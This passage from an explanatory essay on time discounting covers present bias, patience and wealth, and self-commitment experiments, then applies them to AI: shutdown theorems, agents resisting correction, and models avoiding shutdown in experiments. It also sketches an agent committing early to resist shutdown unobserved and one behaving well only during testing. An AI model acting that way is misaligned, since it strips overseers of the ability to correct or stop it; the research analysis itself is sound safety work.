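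Whether the most patient household ends up owning all the capital depends on the model's assumptions. As *Ramsey Equilibrium with Liberal Borrowing* explains, households in the standard model cannot borrow against their future wages. Mitra and Sorger (2013) kept that restriction but used continuous time, and proved that the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin added a steady arrival of new households with no wealth, and found that less patient households can then keep some of the capital.

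The possible effects of present bias are easier to see in a simpler economy, where households live on their capital alone, all earn the same return, and get satisfaction equal to the logarithm of what they consume. Let S be the total weight a household gives to all future periods, with the present given a weight of 1. If later selves each spend a constant share of what they have, leaving 1 per cent more wealth for later raises satisfaction by the same amount in every later period. The household therefore does best by saving a share S/(1 + S) of its wealth. This holds whether it is naive or sophisticated, and for any discount curve with a finite S.

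For a quasi-hyperbolic household, S is βδ/(1 − δ).

| Household | Weight on the future, S | Share of wealth saved each period |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.96 | 24 | 96.0% |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, δ = 0.98 and β = 0.75 | 36.75 | 97.4% |
| Exponential, δ = 0.98 | 49 | 98.0% |

If all three households start with the same wealth, the present-biased household has about four times as much as the less patient exponential household after 100 periods, but only about half as much as the more patient one. It would fall behind the less patient household only if its β were below 0.49. A quasi-hyperbolic household that fixed its discount weights to calendar dates would save 98 per cent from the second period onwards, so its wealth would then grow as fast as that of the more patient exponential household.

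The view that patience matters more than shape holds exactly in this economy, because a household's saving depends only on the total weight it puts on the future. Present bias lowers that total, which slows accumulation but doesn't stop it. The procrastinator in the first example got nothing because it had to take an unpleasant step of fixed size before it could gain anything. A household that saves little by little faces no such step. Present bias should therefore be a bigger obstacle to gains that begin with a large unpleasant step, such as retraining or building a factory, than to the steady growth of an existing fortune.

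### Patience and wealth in Denmark

The best evidence that patient people accumulate more comes from Denmark, where the government keeps detailed records of wealth. *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2015 online experiment with 3,620 people born between 1973 and 1983. At each of five interest rates, participants chose how much money to receive in 8 weeks and how much to postpone, with interest, to 16 weeks. The researchers measured each person's patience by the average share postponed, then looked up that person's wealth in the government records.

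The most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth than the least patient third among people of the same age, and this gap stayed about the same every year from 2001 to 2015. The highest possible patience score was associated with a wealth rank 11.4 percentiles above that of the lowest possible score. The difference in wealth was 215,000 kroner, about half the sample's median. Patience predicted wealth about as well as education did and about half as well as parents' wealth.

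Epper and colleagues could not assign patience at random, so they tried to rule out other explanations. After they adjusted for 70 variables, including education, income, school grades, risk aversion, parents' wealth and the person's own wealth at 18, a difference of 8.5 percentiles remained. They also found no clear link between patience and wealth among people with less than a month's income in easily available savings. This matches the prediction of economic theory that people who cannot borrow end up with similarly little wealth however impatient they are.

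Wealth might make people patient, rather than patience making them wealthy. To check this, the researchers used a 1973 survey in which 2,548 people aged about 18 to 21 chose between a job with an average salary from the start and jobs that began with low pay and later paid more. Those who chose the longest wait for high pay ranked 7.7 percentiles higher in wealth in 2001 than those who chose the average salary. Adjusting for education, income, early wealth and family circumstances reduced the gap to 3.2 percentiles. Because the choices were made decades before wealth was measured, wealth in middle age is unlikely to explain the whole link, though a comfortable childhood could still have made some people both patient and rich.

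In a summary, the University of Copenhagen (2019) says the results suggest "a causal mechanism from patience to wealth inequality". Epper and colleagues are more careful, and write that their evidence on saving "can only be suggestive". Their 70 variables may omit some causes of both patience and wealth. The patience score may also partly measure skill with money. The experiment paid 5 to 25 per cent extra for waiting eight weeks, far more than a bank would, so anyone who compared the offers with ordinary interest rates would have postponed everything, but only 19 per cent of people did. Enke and colleagues found that people misjudge repeated percentages, which makes it a serious possibility that the score reflects financial skill, even after the adjustment for school grades. Patience alone explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in wealth rank, so it poorly predicts how rich any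 one person will be.

The study provides much less evidence about present bias, and Epper and colleagues warn that their experiment, which used money, was not well suited to detecting it. They compared how much people postponed when the earlier payment was immediate and when it was eight weeks away. A little under a third were more impatient when it was immediate, but slightly more than a third were less impatient, a pattern that could come from random mistakes. After the adjustments, the present-biased group ranked 1.2 percentiles higher in wealth than people with no bias, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1.4 to 3.8.

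## Whether animals and people bind themselves when they can

Doubt about rewards, poor forecasts and bad arithmetic do not easily explain why an agent would give something up to restrict its own later choices. Psychologists began testing pigeons for this behaviour around 1970. Economists later offered people locked savings accounts and contracts that penalised them for breaking a plan. Some pigeons and many people accepted such restrictions. But few people would pay much for them, and some people accepted them for reasons that had little to do with present bias.

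### Pigeons that remove a temptation

In 1972 the psychologists Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green offered five pigeons either 2 seconds of food immediately or 4 seconds of food after a 4-second wait. The birds almost always took the smaller meal. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier decision between two keys. One key led to the same choice after T seconds, and the other led, after the same interval, to only the larger meal, still with its 4-second wait. When T was short, the birds kept the choice and then took the smaller meal, but when T was long, up to 16 seconds, they mostly pecked the key that removed the choice. The meals and delays match those in Ainslie and Herrnstein's experiment, so a hyperbolic curve with k = 1 again predicts a switch at T = 3 seconds.

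Ainslie published a second test in 1974, with ten pigeons. A bird could peck a lit key for a small meal at once, or leave the key alone for a few seconds and get a larger one. Most birds pecked the key on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then lit a key of another colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it kept the small-meal key from becoming available. Three of the ten birds pecked the early key consistently and so made themselves wait for the larger meal.

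The pigeons had learned something about what pecking the early key did, since they did not peck it when Ainslie arranged for it to have no effect on the temptation. Without that result, their pecking might have reflected only pigeons' tendency to peck any lit key that comes before food.

The pigeons need not have foreseen that they would otherwise give in. In Rachlin and Green's experiment, the key that kept the choice open led in practice to a small meal after T seconds, because the birds always took it, while the other key led to a large meal after T + 4 seconds. A bird that had learned only this, and discounted delayed food hyperbolically, would switch keys at the same value of T as a bird that foresaw giving in. So would a bird that ranked meals by food per second of waiting, since 4/(T+4) is greater than 2/T once T is above 4. Pigeons can therefore bind themselves to a preference they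 hold while both meals are distant, but this doesn't show whether the preference comes from a taste for the present or from a short-sighted feeding rule.

Pigeons can also fail to keep a commitment. In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose a situation in which the larger meal was available and they were punished for taking the smaller one. They chose this situation more often when it was further off. Once there, they occasionally took the smaller meal anyway and were punished.

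### Learning to bind without foresight

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, explain how an agent could learn, from rewards alone, to bind itself. They tested four attempts to make a temporal-difference learning program discount hyperbolically. Such a program stores a value for each situation and adjusts it towards the next reward plus the discounted value of the next situation. Only one of the four programs could learn to remove a temptation.

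Suppose a program will choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday, but on Monday it can commit to the 30. It stores one value for each situation and halves that value for each day's delay. On Tuesday, having the choice is worth 16, because the program will take the 16, while having only the 30 is worth 15. On Monday it halves these values to 8 and 7.5, so it still prefers to keep the choice. Halving at each step gives the 30 a weight of 1/4 on Monday. A hyperbola would give it a weight of 1/3, making the commitment worth 10, more than the 8 from keeping the choice.

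The successful program was the group of exponential learners that also passed Mazur's slope test. Each learner stores its own values, and the program averages them only when it acts.

| Program | Keeping the choice, valued on Monday | Removing the 16, valued on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| One stored value per situation | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 15 × 1/2 = 7.5 |
| Many learners, γ spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Average of 16γ = 8 | Average of 30γ² = 10 |

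The second program removes the 16, although it never predicts a change of mind. A habit built up from past rewards can therefore look like the strategy of a sophisticated agent. Kurth-Nelson and Redish note that some psychologists think binding requires insight into one's own future impulses, but nobody knows how much it depends on such insight.

Whether an agent binds itself also depends on small details of its discount curve. Kurth-Nelson and Redish compare two people whose choices fit a hyperbola with k of about 1. On that exact curve, a person choosing between 100 dollars now and 150 dollars a day later would take the 100. Six days earlier, they would prefer to be held to the 150, since its discounted value would be 150/8, compared with 100/7 for the 100. But the two people's measured curves departed from the hyperbola in different ways, so one person should accept the restriction and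 the other should avoid it. These are predictions, not observed choices, but they suggest a fitted k is a poor guide to who will bind themselves.

In the laboratory, people wait for a larger reward more often when they can remove the temptation of a smaller one. *Restricting Temptations* (2013) compared several tasks with the same rewards and delays. In one, people had to hold out while a smaller reward stayed within reach. In another, they could rule out the smaller reward in advance. The 58 people in the first study obtained the larger reward more often in the second of these tasks. Those who had most often failed to hold out gained the most, partly because a person who never fails has no room to improve.

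### A savings account that locks

In the best-known field trial, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed a savings account with a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or a total they had chosen, except in an emergency such as a hospital stay. The account paid 4 per cent interest, the same as an ordinary one, so a client with stable plans had no reason to want it.

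The bank's marketers offered the account to 710 randomly chosen clients, and 202 of them, or 28 per cent, opened one. Of these, 140 chose a date and 62 chose a total. Clients could also pay a small fee for a locked money box to which only the bank had the key, and 167 did. The box was easy to break, so it restrained them only weakly.

Before the offer, interviewers had asked clients whether they would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and then 200 in six months or 300 in seven. About 27.5 per cent were more impatient about the near choice, and women in this group were significantly more likely to open the account. The effect for men was in the same direction but not statistically significant. If this impatience reflected only doubt about future payments or careless answers, it would not predict who wanted a locked account, so the link suggests a real conflict between present and later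 preferences.

The link between hyperbolic preferences and opening an account has two weaknesses. Nearly 20 per cent of clients reversed in the opposite direction. Ashraf and colleagues attribute this mostly to noise, and similar noise must have put some people in the hyperbolic group by mistake. The interviewers also asked about rice and ice cream, and those answers did not predict who opened an account. If present bias is strongest for things people consume at once, the answers about food should have predicted this at least as well as the answers about money.

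After a year, the clients assigned to receive the offer had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos more than a control group. This was about 8 dollars, or 81 per cent of what clients had held before the trial. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, each account holder saved about 1,700 pesos more, roughly five days' income for a typical household. But the control group received no visit from the marketers, so some of the gain may have come from the visit itself.

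### Contracts for work and exercise

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in *Working over Time*, tested self-binding by having participants divide tedious work between two dates, once in advance and again when the first date arrived. Participants could then accept a commitment that made their earlier decision more likely to count. Those who had put off more work the second time were more likely to want this commitment, as a theory of present bias predicts.

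The overall numbers fit that theory less well. About 33 per cent of participants showed present bias in dividing the work, yet 59 per cent accepted the commitment when it was free. At least 26 per cent therefore accepted it without having shown any present bias. Few people wanted the commitment at any positive price.

The 33 per cent may be too low. Experimenters commonly carry out only one of a participant's many decisions, chosen at random, so any given decision may not take effect. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared the choices they made two days ahead with those made when work was about to begin. Present bias was far greater when a choice was certain to take effect. If this also holds for other kinds of work, the usual method misses some people who have a reason to bind themselves, though that would not explain why those people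 refuse to pay.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) examined what people mean when they accept a commitment, using a trial with 1,248 members of an American gym. Participants chose between 80 dollars for certain and 80 dollars only if they visited the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never exceed the certain one, so it appealed only to people who wanted to push their later selves to go. The trial also offered participants 80 dollars if they visited *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times.

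| Condition for receiving the 80 dollars | Share who preferred it to 80 dollars for certain |
|---|---|
| At least 8 visits | 64% |
| At least 12 visits | 49% |
| At least 16 visits | 32% |
| Fewer than 8, 12 or 16 visits | 27–34%, depending on the number |

About half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. No one could sensibly want both as a form of self-control. Carrera and colleagues think many people misjudge what an unfamiliar contract is worth, or like to say yes. If people accept contracts for more visits by mistake as often as they accept contracts for fewer, mistakes would explain about half the demand for the 8-visit contract and nearly all the demand for the 16-visit one.

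When few people want something, random mistakes inflate the apparent demand for it. If 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone chooses wrongly 10 per cent of the time, 14 per cent will accept it. To avoid this, Carrera and colleagues also asked what people would pay to receive a bonus for each visit. A person with stable plans who expects to make 8 visits should value an extra dollar per visit at about 8 dollars. If they value it at more, they must also value the change in their own behaviour. Mistakes in both directions cancel out in this measure. On average, participants valued getting their later selves to the gym at 1.78 dollars per visit, so they did want to influence their future behaviour, even though demand for the contracts was a poor measure of this wish.

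Some participants, chosen at random, saw their past attendance and learned that the gym's members tend to overestimate how often they will go. They were less likely than the other participants to take the contracts to exercise more. A person who expects to miss visits also expects to forfeit the 80 dollars, so awareness of present bias can make a contract with a penalty less attractive.

Demand for commitment may be a better sign of inconsistency once the agent has experience with the offer. Carrera and colleagues cite a study of data-entry workers by Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, in which the more inconsistent workers were the ones who accepted commitments, but only after repeated offers. Pigeons in commitment experiments also have many trials in which to learn what each key does.

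### Why people pay so little to be bound

Even an agent that knows its bias exactly may gain little from binding itself. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, describes a worker who chooses an amount of effort e. The effort causes discomfort of e²/2 today and brings a reward of e tomorrow. A worker deciding in advance weights both equally and wants e = 1, which is worth 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. When the day comes, the worker gives the reward only the weight β and chooses e = β, which is worth β − β²/2 by the earlier standard. The loss is

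1/2 − (β − β²/2) = (1 − β)²/2,

which is a share (1 − β)² of what the original plan was worth. With β = 0.9, the worker does 10 per cent less than planned but loses only 1 per cent of the plan's value. With β = 0.75, the loss is about 6 per cent. The worker loses so little because the effort left undone is the part that was least worth doing. A moderate present bias can therefore be real and still not be worth much money to correct.

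Binding also removes the freedom to respond to events. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, built a model to compare this loss with the benefit of binding. An agent must complete a task once and loses a fixed amount for each day it delays. The effort required changes at random from day to day, and nobody else can observe it, so the agent can't sign a contract that depends on it. Its only options are to bind itself to act on the first day or to leave its later selves free.

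Suppose the effort is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 40 dollars, the agent is sophisticated, and β is 0.7. The table gives the expected total of effort and losses from delay.

| Loss per day of delay | If left free | If bound to act on the first day | Gain from binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $15.97 | $20 | −$4.03 |
| $22 | $21.98 | $20 | $1.98 |
| $40 | $20 | $20 | $0 |

In the first row, the free agent waits for a day when the effort is below $14.68. On average, it loses $8.63 while waiting and $7.34 in effort when it acts, for a total of $15.97. Its present bias makes it wait slightly too long. The best rule would be to act whenever the effort is below $20, which would reduce the total to $15. Procrastination therefore loses the agent 97 cents, far less than a deadline would. In the last row, the agent would lose so much by delaying that it acts at once without a deadline.

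The agent wants a deadline only if a day's delay costs it between about $11 and $37, and even then it gains at most $1.98. Laibson estimates that setting up a commitment might cost about $5 in fees and trouble, which is enough to stop the agent in this example from wanting one. If a day's delay costs $5, a deadline would save the agent $3.57 if the effort were always close to $20, but it loses the agent $4.03 when the effort is uncertain.

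An agent that underestimates its bias sees even less reason to bind itself. An agent with a β of 0.7 that expects its later selves to have a β of 0.85 thinks the deadline is worth at most 46 cents, and a fully naive agent would pay nothing for it. The gym trial suggests that underestimates of this size are common. Carrera and colleagues estimate an average β of 0.55, while participants behaved as if they expected 0.84. In the example of the worker choosing how much effort to make, a worker with a β of 0.55 who believes it is 0.84 loses 20 per cent of the plan's value but expects to lose less than 3 per cent.

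People can also be too optimistic about the future without misjudging their own preferences. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Gibson and co-authors test whether people put off work because they are optimistic about how much time they will have later. If so, showing them their past choices should correct that belief and change their plans. The experiment ruled out present bias as the only cause of changed plans, and its results were consistent with optimism. Someone who expects to have plenty of time next week sees no need to commit themselves today.

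Partial awareness of one's own present bias can be worse than none, because it leads people to accept restrictions that are too weak. Suppose a weekly deposit feels like a loss of 10 now and brings a benefit of 12 later. A saver with β = 0.5 needs a later penalty of at least 8 to make the deposit, since 0.5 × (12 + 8) = 10. If the saver believes their β is 0.8, a penalty of 0.5 seems enough. They choose a small penalty, miss the deposit and pay the penalty. John, in *When Commitment Fails*, offered savers in the Philippines an account with regular deposits and a penalty they chose themselves, and 55 per cent of those who opened it defaulted. In the gym trial, Carrera and colleagues estimate that people who took the contracts lost between 8 and 19 dollars each on average, judged by their own long-run preferences.

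### Putting off the commitment itself

Self-binding usually takes effort now and brings its benefit later, so present bias discourages it, as it does any useful chore. In Laibson's example, the sophisticated agent gains at most $1.98 from a deadline. If it had to pay for the deadline today, it would weight that later gain at only 70 per cent and pay at most $1.38.

An agent that wants to bind itself may also keep postponing doing so. Suppose that setting up a locked account takes $5 worth of effort and that each week without it costs the saver $2. The saver has a β of 0.7 but believes it will be 0.85 in future. Acting today feels like a loss of $5, while acting next week feels like a loss of 0.7 × ($5 + $2) = $4.90, so the saver waits. They expect to act next week, because $5 is less than 0.85 × $7 = $5.95. But when next week comes, their β is still 0.7, so they wait again.

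Fully naive savers never reach this point, because they see nothing to protect themselves against. So an agent will endlessly put off binding itself only if it knows about its bias but underestimates it, as the average gym member did.

Animals also put off effort. In *Procrastination by pigeons*, Mazur (1996) found that pigeons would choose more work later over less work now, sometimes even when the later task was at least four times as large. In the commitment experiments, pigeons could bind themselves just by pecking a key that was already lit. Fewer might have done so if it had required much more work.

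The Philippine trial removed much of the trouble of signing up by sending marketers to people's homes and workplaces, which may help explain why 28 per cent accepted. Clients could also arrange automatic transfers into the locked account, but only 2 of the 202 did. Procrastination may explain this, but so may the fact that many clients said they rarely used the accounts the money would have come from.

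Outside experiments, Laibson finds few products that people buy purely to restrict themselves, among them software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. Yet employers and universities routinely impose deadlines, attendance rules and progress reports, and rarely advertise them. Laibson's explanation is that people choose organisations by how well earlier members did. Organisations that make their members work get better results, so they attract people who never asked for discipline. The program with many learners came to remove a temptation in a similar way, since both choices are based on past rewards and neither requires predicting a lapse.

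### Agents that can bind themselves exactly

A computer program might bind itself more easily and precisely than a saver or a pigeon can, and so lose less flexibility. Laibson's agent has to choose between a rigid deadline and complete freedom only because no contract can refer to the effort required on a given day. A program that could adopt the rule "act on the first day when the effort is below $20" would lower its expected total to $15, compared with $15.97 if left free and $20 under a deadline. Binding would always benefit such an agent if its rule covered the situations it later met. If new situations kept arising, flexibility would keep some of its value.

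An agent with β = 0.9 in the worker's position would gain only 1 per cent from binding itself, even if it could do so more precisely than a person could. But a single change to its program could cover every later decision, whereas a person usually has to make separate arrangements for saving, exercise and work. If making that change lost the agent as much as one whole plan was worth, the gains would make up for the loss after about 100 such plans.

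Any agent that misjudges itself could remain naive, and good records may not be enough to correct the mistake. Carrera and colleagues gave gym members information that lowered the members' expected β from 0.86 to 0.78, still far above the estimated 0.55. A program might predict its own choices better by running a copy of itself in the later situation and observing what the copy chose. Learning from rewards could also produce self-binding when the same temptation recurs, as it did for some pigeons, but it would help much less with a choice that comes only once.

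Some people accept commitment contracts because they want to please the person offering them, or because they have difficulty judging what a contract is worth. An agent without these tendencies might accept fewer restrictions than people do when they are free. The take-up rates of 28 to 64 per cent in these trials therefore can't be used to estimate how often a present-biased program would bind itself.

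An agent may put off binding itself even when doing so takes little effort. A partly naive agent that expects to bind itself next period will wait if it loses little enough by delaying one period. A person who reconsiders once a day may lose enough in a day to act. But if a program reconsiders a thousand times a second, and its present bias covers only the current step, it loses almost nothing by waiting for the next one. It could then keep postponing even a change to itself that takes very little effort.

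## How time preference affects shutdown and correction

Self-binding lets an agent decide now what its later selves can do. When designers shut an agent down or change its goals, they make that decision instead. How much the agent would give up to stop them depends partly on the weight it gives to the time afterward.

### Why patient agents give up more

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that knows it has a shutdown button and can spend resources either to keep people from pressing it or to make them press it. The third theorem, which concerns patience, describes each possible course of events as a list of numbers showing how well the agent achieves its goals at each step. The list ends with "shutdown" if somebody presses the button.

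The theorem makes four assumptions about the agent's preferences:

- Its preference between two courses of events doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It cares only about the numbers and the step at which shutdown comes.
- It can compare any two courses. It either prefers one or is exactly indifferent, so that the slightest improvement to either would decide the matter. This property is called *completeness*.
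- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.

The agent must also be patient in at least one case, meaning that it would accept a smaller number at an early step in exchange for a larger one later, and would refuse some trade in the other direction.

Let "running" be the course in which the agent continues, and "stopped" the same course cut short by the button. Consider two variants of "running". In the first, the agent gives up an amount e early and gains more later. In the second, it gains e early and loses more later. Because the agent is patient, it prefers the first variant to "running", and "running" to the second. By completeness, it likes "running" at least as much as "stopped", or the reverse. If it likes "running" at least as much, it prefers the first variant to "stopped", so it would give up e to avoid shutdown. If it likes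 "stopped" at least as much, it prefers "stopped" to the second variant, so it would forgo e to bring about shutdown.

Thornley gives the example of an agent that discovers facts and would rather find 101 at the second step than 50 at the first. If the agent values a step with no discoveries the same as being shut down, it will give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent a shutdown at the second and find 101.

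The proof defines patience by the trades an agent would accept, and does not assume exponential discounting or any other discount function. If the agent does use discount weights, it will give up at most D(t) × G now for a gain of G after t steps. For a gain of 101 at the next step, an agent with D(1) = 0.5 would give up at most 50.5, and one with D(1) = 0.9 would give up at most 90.9. More patient agents will therefore sacrifice more for the same gain, whatever the shape of their discount curves.

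The conclusion is close to the assumptions. An agent that makes sacrifices now for later benefits will also make them to influence a shutdown that decides whether it gets those benefits. The theorem doesn't show how much the agent would sacrifice merely to stay on, because the same sacrifice also secures the later gain. It is mainly useful for showing that designers cannot rely on the effort of resisting to deter the agent. Thornley argues that an agent must be patient to be useful, and that the more patient it is, the more effort it will think worthwhile.

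Patience can make an agent try harder to be shut down. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a request to shut down is evidence that something may go badly wrong if the agent continues. An agent that cares about the harm may therefore want to be shut down. By Thornley's theorem, a patient agent of this kind would give up more than an impatient one to ensure its shutdown.

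### Three agents facing the same shutdown

Thornley does not apply the theorem to particular discount curves, so the following comparison goes beyond it. Suppose that people plan to shut an agent down in year 10. If the agent prevents this, it will gain one unit in every year from 10 to 100. One agent has sliding hyperbolic weights with k = 1 per year. Another had the same weights in year 0 and fixed them to calendar dates. The third discounts exponentially with δ of about 0.879, which makes it value the extra years as much as the others do in year 0. (Matching the curves on another date would change the figures.)

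| Agent | Most it would give up in year 0 | Most it would give up in year 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, sliding weights | 2.27 | 4.1 |
| Hyperbolic, weights fixed in year 0 | 2.27 | 22.7 |
| Exponential | 2.27 | 7.3 |

The agent that fixed its weights becomes more patient as it ages, so by year 9 it would give up more than five times as much to avoid shutdown as the agent that did not. An edit that stabilises an agent's plans can therefore make the agent much harder to shut down later.

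Now suppose the only way to prevent the shutdown is to give up 10 units in year 9. The exponential agent never plans to do this. The agent with fixed weights plans to do it and does. The agent with sliding weights also plans to do it, because in year 0 the sacrifice has a weight of 1/10 and so counts for 1, which is less than the gain of 2.27. In year 9, however, the sacrifice counts for the full 10 and the gain for only 4.1, so the agent lets the shutdown go ahead.

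If that agent is naive, it will be easier to shut down than its plans suggest. If it is sophisticated, it knows in year 0 that it will give way, and it would sacrifice up to 1.27 then to commit itself to resisting. Its resistance would then come years before the shutdown, when its designers might not be looking for it.

Sliding weights can also make an agent resist an interruption it had planned to accept. Suppose engineers want to pause an agent on Tuesday for a repair. The agent will lose 16 units of value that day because of the pause, but gain 30 on Wednesday because of the repair. With weights of 1/(1+t), the agent is in favor of the repair when it decides on Monday, but tries to avoid it when Tuesday comes.

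Researchers have learned little about patience from shutdown experiments so far. Thorstad describes one by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. The models stood to lose only the next few problems, and most of the effect seems to have come from unclear instructions, so the results don't show how much weight a model gives to its distant future.

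### The same motive for binding and for resisting correction

The preferences of an agent with sliding weights change on a schedule, and a designer's correction also changes them, from outside. By the agent's present standards, either change leads its later self to make worse choices, so the agent has the same kind of reason to interfere with both.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) analyse agents that can replace their own goals at any step. They find that what such an agent does depends on which goals it uses to judge the future and on whether it foresees how changing its goals will affect its behaviour.

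| Type of agent | Goals it uses to judge the future | What it expects of its later self | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Those it will have then | Makes no difference to the result | Gives itself goals that are always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present ones | Will act as it would act now | Doesn't care whether it changes itself, so may do so by accident |
| Realistic | Its present ones | Will act on whatever goals it then has | Makes only changes that serve its present goals |

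They illustrate this with a chess program that finds a bug that lets it reset its own goals. A hedonistic program would make every position count as a perfect success. A realistic program would leave its goals alone, because a later self satisfied with any move would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues prove that however a realistic agent modifies itself, it will still act optimally by its original goals. They note that if its designers got those goals wrong and want to change them, the agent will resist. An agent designed to revise its goals as it learns from people may want to modify itself to stop learning. It would then be resisting a change that was part of its own design, which is close to what happens with sliding weights.

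Their theorems assume a constant discount factor, so applying them to changing weights goes beyond what they prove. With sliding weights, an agent's ranking of its later options changes over time even if nobody modifies its code. The same rule therefore leads an agent with a constant discount factor to keep its time preferences unchanged, and an agent with sliding weights to fix them to calendar dates.

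The choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday shows how close the two motives are. On Monday, a sophisticated agent with sliding weights would give up as much as 2 to stop them from sliding, because it values waiting at 10 and taking the 16 at 8. Suppose a second agent has already fixed its weights, and its engineers plan to restore the sliding ones overnight. It also stands to lose 2, so it would give up as much as 2 to stop the engineers.

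Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent resembles the naive agent of economics, since both expect their later selves to carry on with the present plan. It has no reason to bind itself or resist correction, because it doesn't expect binding or correction to change what it does. The realistic agent resembles the sophisticated agent of economics and has reason to do both. Better foresight can therefore make an agent less corrigible even if its goals and discount curve stay the same.

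A hedonistic agent, which judges each future choice by the preferences it would have at the time, would not mind sliding weights, but it might not be corrigible. It welcomes a correction that makes its goals easier to satisfy and has reason to fight one that makes them harder to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues warn that after giving itself perfect satisfaction, such an agent may care only about surviving to enjoy it, and so be hard to stop.

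The parallel is weaker when a correction carries information. A correction suggests that the agent's designers have noticed a mistake, whereas the shift from Monday's weights to Tuesday's gives the agent no information about the world. Thorstad compares an agent corrected in this way to a dog that wants to eat something it found in the street but drops it when told to. An agent that wants to do what people want can treat a correction as a better guide to its own goal. It could then accept the correction and still have good reason to stop its weights from shifting.

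An agent that left its sliding weights alone would not necessarily accept correction either. It might leave them alone because it can't edit its code, or because it is naive and sees no need to. Only some reasons for tolerating a scheduled change, such as a general dislike of interfering with its own goals, would also lead it to tolerate a change made by its designers.

### Compensating an agent for each change

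The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggests one way to keep an agent from resisting changes to its time preferences. His *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* describes a strange side effect of discounting from a fixed date. Suppose an agent discounts by 10 per cent a year from year 0 and thinks there is a 0.1 per cent chance that time travel is possible. After about 70 years, a present reward counts for roughly 0.1 per cent of the same reward in year 0. From then on, Armstrong argues, the agent would do best to spend its time looking for a way to travel back.

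This behaviour is time-consistent, since the agent in year 0 would want its later self to search. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem covers only choices among future dates, which rescaling an agent's weights does not change. Rescaling does affect the agent's choices if it thinks it can affect the past. The problem would arise more slowly with a fixed hyperbola. With k = 1 per year, a reward in year 70 would still count for 1.4 per cent as much as one in year 0, and the figure would not fall to 0.1 per cent until year 999.

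Armstrong's remedy is to keep changing the agent's utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. Each change would cut the weight of the past to little or nothing and give the agent enough utility to make up for whatever it lost. The agent would then have no reason to resist the changes, and its discount curve would keep moving forward with the present.

The same method might get an agent with hyperbolic discounting to let its discount weights shift over time, though Armstrong does not propose this. On Monday, the agent expects to lose 2 units of utility when the weights shift. If the designers added 2 to its utility for allowing the shift, it would no longer gain anything by preventing it. But the designers would have to calculate the right amount for every situation the agent might face, and on Tuesday the agent would still make the choice it had regretted in advance on Monday.

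Armstrong has also proposed a correcting term that would make an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. Thornley thinks this idea shows some promise. It avoids the theorems because the agent's preferences would depend on its available options. But Thornley adds that Soares and colleagues have found several ways such an agent could still fail to be safe to shut down.

Armstrong points out that time travel is a loophole in the plan. The agent could build other agents to research time travel and bring resources back to the present to raise its current utility. Limiting its utility at any one time would reduce this risk. Readers of the proposal objected that a valuable discovery is not worth pursuing if an extra hour of research hardly makes it more likely, and that 0.1 per cent is far too high a probability. Armstrong replied that exponential discounting eventually overcomes any small probability.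 That is correct, and at 10 per cent a year it takes only about 22 years of discounting to offset each further tenfold drop in probability.

### Making an agent very impatient

If patience leads agents to interfere with shutdown, designers could try to build impatient ones. Thornley suggests rewarding an agent less during training for later results, and calls the approach promising. But impatience also makes an agent less useful. Designers would also have to make sure that resisting shutdown always took more effort than the agent thought worthwhile.

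An exponential agent would give up only a limited amount now to avoid shutdown. Suppose that avoiding shutdown would bring it one unit at every later step, forever. It would give up at most 1 unit now with δ = 0.5, 9 with δ = 0.9, and 99 with δ = 0.99. With a plain hyperbola, there is no such limit, although the weights over the next 1,000 steps add up to only about 6.5.

Steep discounting would also weaken one argument that trained agents will avoid shutdown. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), consider an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, where it can either shut itself down or go to a state that it can revisit repeatedly. Like Turner and colleagues, they take a goal that makes shutdown the best choice and swap the rewards of the two states. A patient enough agent then avoids shutdown, because it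 receives the other state's reward on every visit. For example, if shutdown is one step away and the agent needs ten steps to reach the other state but can then stay there, the swap is sure to make the agent avoid shutdown only if γ is above about 0.82.

This argument may not have been strong to begin with, because it treats all goals that fit the agent's training as equally likely. Thorstad raises much the same objection to this assumption as to Turner and colleagues' theorems, and adds that language models apply what they have learned to new situations.

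Some writers on AI safety suggest making an agent impatient only during testing, so that it reveals any bad aims early. For example, a program that wants only to make paperclips might be able to steal enough wire during a test for 10 extra paperclips, but its operators would then switch it off. If it behaved well, they would come to trust it, and a week later it could turn the whole planet into 6 × 10^27 paperclips. A patient program would therefore behave well during the test, and the operators would learn nothing about what it wants.

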